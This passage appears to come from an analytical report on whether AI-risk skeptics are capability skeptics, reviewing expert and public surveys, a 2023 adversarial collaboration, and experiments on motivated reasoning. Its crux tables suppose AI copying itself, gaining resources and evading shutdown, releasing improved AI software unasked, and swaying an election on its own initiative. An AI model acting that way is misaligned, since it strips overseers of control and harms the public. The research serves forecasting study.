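The selection of respondents can change the level of the estimates even more than it changes the correlation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which asked nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment by AI as a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, while the audience's median before the event began was in the range from 40 to 60 percent. Small changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of this tenfold difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical.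 Selection may also affect capability forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and so too few capability skeptics.

### Separating disagreement about arrival from disagreement about effects

The research by Karger and colleagues, who traced economists' disagreement mainly to differing views about the effects of capable AI, is the best model for a more direct test. Researchers could apply the same method to catastrophic risk with some changes.

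For outcomes such as economic growth, each economist gave a middle forecast with a low and a high one, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers and worked out what each economist must expect if progress is not rapid. (They left out anyone whose answers made this impossible.) They then combined the economists' distributions into one, as if they had drawn a scenario at random, then an economist, and then an outcome from that economist's forecast for that scenario. The variance of the combined distribution splits exactly into four parts:

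| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expecting different outcomes in the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

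The second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. The other two measure each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

The fourth row is small for a particular reason. It equals

Var(p) × (R − S)²

where p is an economist's probability of rapid progress, and R and S are the panel's average forecasts with and without it. A low value could mean that the economists agree about AI progress, or that they think it makes little difference to the outcome. Here the economists disagreed a good deal about progress. The middle half gave the slow scenario anything from 16.8 to 60 percent. But their median forecasts of annual growth to 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one, which is a narrow gap compared with their uncertainty about growth in either scenario.

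The method can also give the opposite answer. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent and 2.4 percent. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for about 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for about 3 percent. The result for economists therefore can't be assumed to hold for forecasts of catastrophe, where LEAP's experts judged the risk to be five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress.

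A version for catastrophic risk would need each person's probability for every scenario and their estimate of the risk if that scenario occurred. The scenarios would have to extend well beyond 2030 and include one in which AI never becomes much more capable, because the most confident capability skeptics expect that outcome. The sample would need people from all four combinations of belief. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed their survey, which took eight hours on average, so finding enough committed skeptics would be difficult.

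The mathematics would also have to change, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and a single probability already expresses a forecaster's uncertainty about it. The interesting variation is between people's total estimates. On an ordinary percentage scale, a few people who say 50 percent or more would produce most of that variation, while the difference between 0.01 and 1 percent would barely register, although risk skeptics differ mostly in that range. Logarithms solve this by treating every tenfold difference alike. In the simplest case, where all the risk comes from AGI, a person's total risk is p × c, with p now the chance that AGI arrives and c the conditional risk if it does. Then

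Var(log total) = Var(log p) + Var(log c) + 2 Cov(log p, log c)

The first two terms measure how much people disagree about arrival and about danger. The covariance measures whether those who think AGI unlikely also think it less dangerous. Consistency alone would leave it at about zero, so a large positive value would point to a further cause. (Anyone who answers exactly zero would need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm.)

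### How wording changes the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and how good or bad its long-run effects would be for humanity. The second question told participants to assume that such machines will exist at some point, so it measured conditional risk. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5 percent chance, and the mean was 9 percent. One in ten put the chance at 25 percent or more. Researchers could compare each person's answers to the two questions.

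However, the wording would make the result hard to interpret. Another question in the survey, which the Harvard researchers adapted, asked for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without telling people to assume anything about machine intelligence. The median answer was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. The assumption in the other question should, if anything, have made its answers higher, unless people think weaker AI is more dangerous. Its lower mean probably reflects the different descriptions of the bad outcome or the different people who answered.

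Answers about arrival dates depended even more on wording. Researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but their median for the full automation of all occupations was about 69 years later, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. The two dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up every occupation. A researcher could look like a capability skeptic on one question and an enthusiast on the other. Anyone studying whether capability skepticism is linked to dismissing AI risk would have to check that the link appears with both wordings.

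### The public expects less from AI and likes it less

Members of the public expect slower progress than experts do, and fewer disasters. The LEAP surveys of April to June 2026, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, put the same questions to three groups:

| | Public | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
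| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The group that expected the fastest progress also gave the highest probability to a major harm event, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the group that expected the slowest progress gave the lowest. We would expect this pattern if people's beliefs were consistent, since more capable systems will do more jobs in which a failure can kill people. But three group medians can't show that individuals within each group connect the two beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

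The last row of the table doesn't fit a simple division into optimists and pessimists. Superforecasters thought a major harm event most likely but were the most positive about AI overall, while the public thought one least likely and was the least positive. Only 36.9 percent of the public expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions and 39 percent expected it to make them worse, whereas 58.3 percent of experts expected an improvement. Someone who expects AI to be mediocre but to spread everywhere could reasonably give all of the public's typical answers.

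The public also seems worried about the largest dangers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. This is compatible with the 35 percent median for a harm event, because "moderate" has no fixed value and people may use it for a small chance of something terrible. When researchers have asked for numerical estimates, the public's have been close to the experts'. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compared estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. College graduates put it at 2 percent and AI experts at 3 percent, while superforecasters, who in 2026 gave the highest probability of a major harm event, put it at only 0.38 percent. Mandel thought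 the agreement between experts and the public was unusual and its causes unclear, since the public has often feared technologies such as nuclear power more than experts do.

The public is gloomier about AI than the experts are, so its slower forecasts are unlikely to come from wishful thinking. A simpler explanation is that most people don't follow measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In May 2026, while the first of these surveys was still open, METR published a result for a new model that already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

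## Whether risk estimates move when capability forecasts prove wrong

If someone thinks AI is harmless because its progress will soon stall, they should become more worried when progress continues. If their risk estimate stays low, it must have depended on something else. They may have a good reason to think that highly capable AI would be safe, or they may just want to believe it.

An ideal test would ask the same people about AI's capabilities and its dangers, wait until some of their capability forecasts proved wrong, and then ask again. Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Participants in a 2022 tournament made forecasts on both subjects, and by 2025 AI had exceeded many of the capability forecasts. In a 2023 follow-up study, researchers asked skeptics in advance which developments would change their minds. More recently, the LEAP panel has answered one question about AI's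 impact twice.

### How far a surprise should move someone

A surprise about capabilities affects total risk through p, the chance of rapid progress, in the formula S + p × (R − S). Bayes' theorem gives the new value of p:

new p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the chance of the surprising event if progress is rapid, and b is its chance if progress is slow.

In 2022, two hypothetical forecasters, Dana and Omar, each gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Each also gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance. They agreed that the risk was 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, which are the LEAP medians used earlier. They disagreed only about what a gold medal would show about the pace of progress.

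| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gold if progress is rapid | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of gold if progress is slow | 0.33% | 2.1% |
| Overall chance of gold | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of rapid progress, after the gold | 87% | 17% |
| Total risk before the gold | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Total risk after the gold | 9.0% | 3.4% |

Omar thinks contest mathematics is a narrow skill that AI might master even if it improves slowly elsewhere. The gold medal surprised him and Dana equally. Dana's risk estimate tripled while Omar's rose by about a fifth, and both responses were correct. A critic can't tell how much more worried someone should be just from how badly their forecast missed.

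Some surprises could make a person less worried about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 forecasters how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimate of AI risk, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. One forecaster who would lower it reasoned that such a year would mean very powerful AI had arrived and people had survived it.

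### What forecasters missed in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

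Both groups expected too little of AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

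AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Improvements in language models drove all four results, so these results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and they also saw much less danger of extinction. This looks like the pattern that critics describe, but the tournament's climate questions suggest an innocent explanation, which is that superforecasters may expect less technological change than experts do in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, while the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true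 figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected a smaller fall in the price of green hydrogen than experts did, and both groups were again too optimistic.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology. A habit of expecting technology to change slowly would explain the low forecasts in both areas, while a wish for AI to be harmless wouldn't explain the low forecasts for carbon capture. However, two climate questions are not much evidence for such a habit.

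### What the missing correlation means

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who saw great danger by 2100 were about as accurate on short-run questions as people who saw little, so the tournament results are not a reason to trust either side's risk estimates.

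The result doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the participants gave their risk estimates in 2022, before they could learn how their other forecasts had turned out. Finding out whether the surprises changed their estimates would require asking the same people again.

The accuracy scores also mix AI with other subjects. A participant who badly underestimated AI but rightly expected little from carbon capture could get an average score. A better test of the charge against capability skeptics would compare each person's errors on the AI questions alone with their estimate of AI risk. That correlation might not be zero, because superforecasters as a group gave lower answers to both.

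The data can't exclude a modest link even for overall accuracy. With 169 people, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also obscures real differences in skill, especially when many of the questions concern unlikely events that didn't happen. On these questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15.

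More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds and look for it together. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

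The researchers chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

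The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

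Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They were less worried despite the powerful new model because they now expected a better response to the danger. If a skeptic's estimate fails to rise after an AI advance, similar news about the response to AI risk could be the reason.

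Opponents in other fields also often fail to persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* classes the other 41 percent of answers as "complicated". The lack of movement on AI risk is therefore weak evidence that either side was unusually stubborn.

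### How a crux changes an estimate

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues and their participants came up with about 250 candidates and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The risk if it didn't happen follows from those answers:

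risk if not = (current risk − chance of event × risk if it happens) / (1 − chance of event)

In the researchers' example, a forecaster called Alice puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28 percent if it did. If it didn't, her estimate would have to fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7 percent. Either outcome would change her estimate, but the changes, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, because if she expected her estimate to be higher on average in 2030, she should raise it now.

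To compare cruxes, the researchers calculated how much knowing each answer would improve a person's forecast on average, using a logarithmic score. Alice's crux would improve her forecast by 0.0045, while learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 0.217. Her crux therefore provides about 2 percent of the information that certainty would, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

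The same arithmetic limits how likely a skeptic can consider a large increase in their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't coherently assign more than a 10 percent chance to later putting it above 1 percent, because their current estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1 percent.

The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the typical pair of opponents, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

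| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. If they don't, it will shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a positive finding and calculated that learning the result would reduce the disagreement by about 5 percent on average. Most of that reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators don't find the abilities.

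### What would have changed the skeptics' minds

The crux forecasts show in advance whether the skeptics' low risk estimates depended on AI failing to reach particular milestones. These are the group medians:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance of it | Concerned group's chance of it | Skeptics' risk estimate if it happens | Skeptics' risk estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
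| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software, unasked | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

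The skeptics expected at least as much from AI in coding and mathematics as the concerned group did, and success would barely have affected their risk estimates. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems among Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems. Because the skeptics said in 2023 that a proof of one of these wouldn't alarm them, an unchanged estimate after such a proof would not be a sign of wishful thinking.

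The skeptics would have responded much more strongly to signs that AI was acting against people's wishes. They would have multiplied their risk estimates by about ten if evaluators found that AI could evade shutdown, or if AI swayed an election by itself. They thought both events very unlikely. This suggests that their low estimates rested mainly on the belief that people would keep AI under control.

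The pace of AI progress still mattered to the skeptics. If global corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic would halve their risk estimate to 0.05 percent. Many also doubted that AI would soon match people at everything. Some expected a long tail of important tasks to need people, and some thought physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. Although the skeptics thought AI would very probably surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100, their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Nothing that happens by 2030 could prove the 2450 forecast wrong, so progress on today's benchmarks tests only part of their capability skepticism.

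People may not react as they predict. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their risk estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying more attention. Their answers could also change with more thought. Asked about the risk if two escalating AI disasters happened, they gave a median estimate of 37 percent after about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent after about an hour.

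### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with or didn't understand each other's arguments. They found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little of it, as resolving even the best cruxes would close only a small part of the gap. The researchers admitted that they might have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. A skeptic might not be worried by an AI mathematician or an AI programmer alone, but might worry if both existed alongside capable robots.

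The evidence was stronger for the hypothesis that the groups had different long-term expectations. The researchers asked about a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimates were:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
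| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The groups' risk estimates for the next thousand years are close, but much of the narrowing comes from using a wider definition of harm. For 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times theirs for the wider set of harms. Many of these skeptics were therefore not dismissing AI risk in general. One of them said that a 1 percent risk would be high.

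The last hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews, with skeptics assuming, for example, that the world changes slowly. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would keep surviving alongside machines smarter than themselves.

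A concerned participant noticed that this affected how people calculated the risk. Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with an even chance, the skeptics' method gives a 3 percent chance of extinction and the other method gives 97 percent. People can reach a very low or very high estimate this way without wanting it to be true.

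Because the two groups' views did not converge, the researchers asked how far people's beliefs came from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from "other, potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to evidence. They pointed readers to research on motivated reasoning. But their remark applied to both groups, and the study did not measure what the participants wanted to be true.

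### Asking the same people again

LEAP comes closer to the ideal test because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's benchmark results had already exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations.

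In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040. The question used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average level forecast in 2025 | Average level forecast in 2026 | Change |
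|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did, closing much of the gap between the two groups. Their most common view shifted from AI being the technology of a decade, like credit cards, in 2025 to the technology of a century, like electricity, by 2026. The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised theirs by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by as much.

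These forecasts don't show whether anyone became more worried, because a technology can be as important as agriculture without causing a catastrophe. LEAP has no published risk estimates from 2025 to compare with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, gives the panel's forecasts of AI catastrophe but no earlier figure. The next wave, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, focused on AI's benefits.

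Comparing LEAP with the 2022 tournament can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the two panels consisted of different people. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and LEAP's median expert gave 10 percent in 2026, even assuming rapid progress.

If LEAP repeats its catastrophe question, it should compare the change in each person's risk estimate with the change in their capability forecast. Even if experts update consistently, the change in risk could easily be too small to show up in group medians. With the conditional risks used for Dana and Omar, an expert who raised their estimated chance of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent should raise their total risk estimate only from 2.8 to 3.6 percent.

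## What experiments on motivated reasoning can and cannot show

Surveys and repeated forecasts can show that a person's risk estimate doesn't follow from what they expect of AI, but they can't show that the person's wishes caused the mismatch. Experiments can come closer, because researchers can give people a reason to want one answer, keep the evidence the same, and see whether their answers change. In some of these experiments, threats or unwelcome remedies changed people's beliefs, but a large test of motivated climate denial found no effect. None of the experiments described here measured forecasts of AI capability.

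### How a wish can affect a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of the mechanism. People who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, but their wish affects which memories and rules of thumb they use. Someone who wants to believe that they will do well at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that their search was selective, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

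The need for a justification also limits what people can believe. Kunda points out that people often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. A person who wants AI to stall can't easily persuade themselves that it is bad at contest mathematics, now that it has reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. They can much more easily justify a pessimistic forecast of AI capabilities in 2060, because they can recall many failed predictions from the history of AI. If Kunda is right, wishes should affect long-range forecasts and estimates of conditional risk more than they affect beliefs about what AI can do today.

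Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people wanted only to be accurate, usually because they expected to have to justify their judgments to others. These people thought more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they had this reason to be accurate before they saw the evidence. In one experiment, however, careful thought made people give more weight to irrelevant details. Forecasting tournaments announce in advance that they reward accuracy, which should restrain wishful thinking on questions that will soon have answers. The reward gives people much less reason to be careful about a question with a deadline in 2100.

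### Why a motive is hard to tell from a prior belief

In the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment said to show motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. People might reach conclusions that suit them because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda called this the most damaging criticism of the field, and some theorists concluded that experiments could never settle the matter.

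A simple example using Bayes' theorem reproduces the difficulty. Suppose a testing organization reports that an AI system can do a company's accounts unaided. Before the report, Ana put the chance that AI could do this at 50 percent, and Ben put it at 5 percent. Both think there is an 80 percent chance that the organization is reliable, in which case its reports are always right. If it is unreliable, it reports success half the time, whether or not the system can do the work.

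| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI can do the accounts, before the report | 50% | 5% |
| Chance after the report | 90% | 32% |
| Chance that the organization is reliable, before the report | 80% | 80% |
| Chance after the report | 80% | 29% |

For Ben, the chance that the organization was reliable and correctly reported success was 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, and the chance that it was unreliable and reported success was 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, so the report probably came from an unreliable organization. Ben now distrusts the testers only because they told him something he found implausible. His arithmetic is correct and he doesn't care how good AI is at accounting, but a critic would still say that he is explaining away unwelcome evidence.

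Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that people who reject climate science may be trying to be accurate but trusting different sources, and that most studies can't distinguish this from reasoning toward a conclusion they want. Many of those studies compare Republicans with Democrats, who differ in what they already believe and whom they trust as well as in the conclusions they want.

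Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers divide people at random, the groups will on average have the same prior beliefs and the same trust in sources. The researchers can then give one group a reason to want a particular answer. That reason must contain no information about the question itself, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. If this condition is met, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the reason.

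### Wishful thinking under threat

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence that fear can distort judgment. It reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify these patterns correctly than the harmless ones. A general distraction, such as nervousness about the shocks, is an unlikely explanation because it should have made people worse at identifying the harmless patterns as well.

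The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying more for accuracy reduced it only where extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Forecasts of AI several decades ahead are highly ambiguous, and effort cannot make them clear. If the result carries over, telling people to think harder about the long run may not remove any wishful thinking.

Engelmann and colleagues also found that wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns led to gains of money instead of losses. This fits Turing's diagnosis, that people reject thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful, better than it fits the idea that investors talk themselves into believing whatever would make them rich. (An investor who already owns shares in AI companies also has something to lose.)

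A laboratory shock is personal and imminent, whereas most people don't feel that an AI catastrophe is either. Participants also judged something they could see, which is a different task from forecasting. Someone who is frightened of AI can reassure themselves by deciding either that it will never become very capable or that capable AI will be safe, and these experiments don't show which they would choose.

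### Disliking the remedy

Critics often attribute capability skepticism to a more political motive, the wish to avoid regulation. Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested it in four studies in *Solution Aversion*. One found that Americans who expected climate policies to damage the economy were more skeptical of climate change. Because this was only a correlation, Campbell and Kay followed it with an experiment. They presented the same climate science to everyone, but told some participants about government regulation as the remedy and others about a free-market remedy.

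Among Republicans, 22 percent agreed with the climate science when the remedy was regulation and 55 percent when it was friendly to the free market. A 2014 Bangor Daily News column, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, instead gave 17 and 64 percent as the shares of Republicans who agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

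If we take the result at face value and assume that the free-market remedy put no one off, the Republicans fall into three groups. Twenty-two percent would agree with the science whichever remedy they read about, 33 percent would agree only if they liked the remedy, and 45 percent would disagree either way. The remedy therefore made the difference for about 42 percent (33 out of 78) of those who disagreed when it was regulation. So even though the effect was very large, a critic who told one of these skeptics that they were only reacting to the threat of regulation would have been wrong more often than right.

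Solution aversion extends beyond Republicans and climate change. Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern for the health effects of air pollution, where the proposed remedy mattered more to people who believed more strongly in free markets. When they presented looser gun laws as a remedy for burglars attacking people in their homes, supporters of gun control tended to downplay how common these crimes are. By the same logic, someone who favors regulating AI might have a reason to overestimate its capabilities.

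Campbell and Kay assigned the remedies at random, so the two groups' prior beliefs can't explain the results. But if a text about climate change recommends regulation, a Republican reader may infer that a political opponent wrote it, and trust its account of the science less. If it recommends green technology and free markets, the author sounds like an ally. This is the same problem of trust that Druckman and McGrath described, and random assignment doesn't solve it, because changing the remedy also changed who seemed to have written the text. Some participants may also have believed the science but said otherwise to express opposition to regulation.

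The size of the effect is also uncertain. Campbell and Kay noted that larger samples would give a clearer picture, according to Duke Today (2014). If, for example, 30 Republicans had read about each remedy, the 95 percent interval around the 33-point difference would run from about 10 to 56 points, so the true effect could be less than a third of the one observed.

Graham Dixon of Ohio State University and his co-authors later ran a related test, which he discussed with the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. They also found that conservatives were more accepting of climate change after reading about free-market solutions. Their result supports Campbell and Kay's, but the objection about trust applies to both.

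More recent work gives reason to expect smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first repeated tests of three highly cited ways of presenting climate change and found limited evidence, among 3,216 participants, that they are persuasive. It then compared the ten most-cited messages in a single experiment with 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Campbell, one of the two psychologists behind the solution aversion studies, was a co-author.

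This study tested climate messages in general and did not repeat the solution aversion experiment, but its results still bear on the theory. No message had an effect anywhere near 33 points. The messages also worked about equally well on members of both parties, while solution aversion implies that a free-market remedy should reassure Republicans in particular. The remedy probably has some influence on beliefs, but probably much less than the 2014 figures imply.

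### An excuse worth $20

People may also doubt a danger because their doubt excuses something they do. An engineer paid to build advanced AI, for example, would feel better about the job if the risks were imaginary. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested for this kind of motive among 4,000 US adults in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the design before they collected data and so couldn't reject the paper for finding no effect.

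About 1,600 of the participants took part in the main test. Half could cancel a $20 donation to a climate nonprofit and keep the money. The rest could only divide $20 between two climate nonprofits, so they had no selfish act to excuse. Everyone then got a surprise question about how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. An accurate answer could earn up to $4, although a computer picked only one in ten participants for payment.

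Around 41 percent of those who could keep the money did so. If they were looking for an excuse, they should have exaggerated the scientists' doubts. But the tempted group's average guess was lower than the other group's, at 33.3 scientists against 35.6. The difference could be due to chance, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 fewer scientists to 0.8 more.

That interval suggests that the predicted effect is small, if it exists. If only the people who kept the money distorted their beliefs, their average distortion was at most about 2 scientists (0.84 divided by 0.41). Republicans and Democrats in the untempted group differed by 13 scientists, so the wish to excuse this particular act explains hardly any of the gap between the parties.

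Stoetzer and Zimmermann noted that they could have missed a larger effect because people who resisted the temptation may have become more convinced that climate change is serious, offsetting any excuses made by the others. Some of the data fit this explanation, since the median guess in the tempted group was 5 scientists lower. They treated this analysis as exploratory because it wasn't part of the registered plan.

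Two further tests gave similar results. In one, participants chose between an accurate video about climate change and a slanted one that disputed the science. About half picked the slanted video whether or not they had been able to keep the donation (49.7 percent against 51.5). In the other, some people knew about the videos before they decided whether to keep the money, so they had an excuse ready. About 44 percent of them kept it, compared with 41 percent of people who didn't know, a difference that again could be chance.

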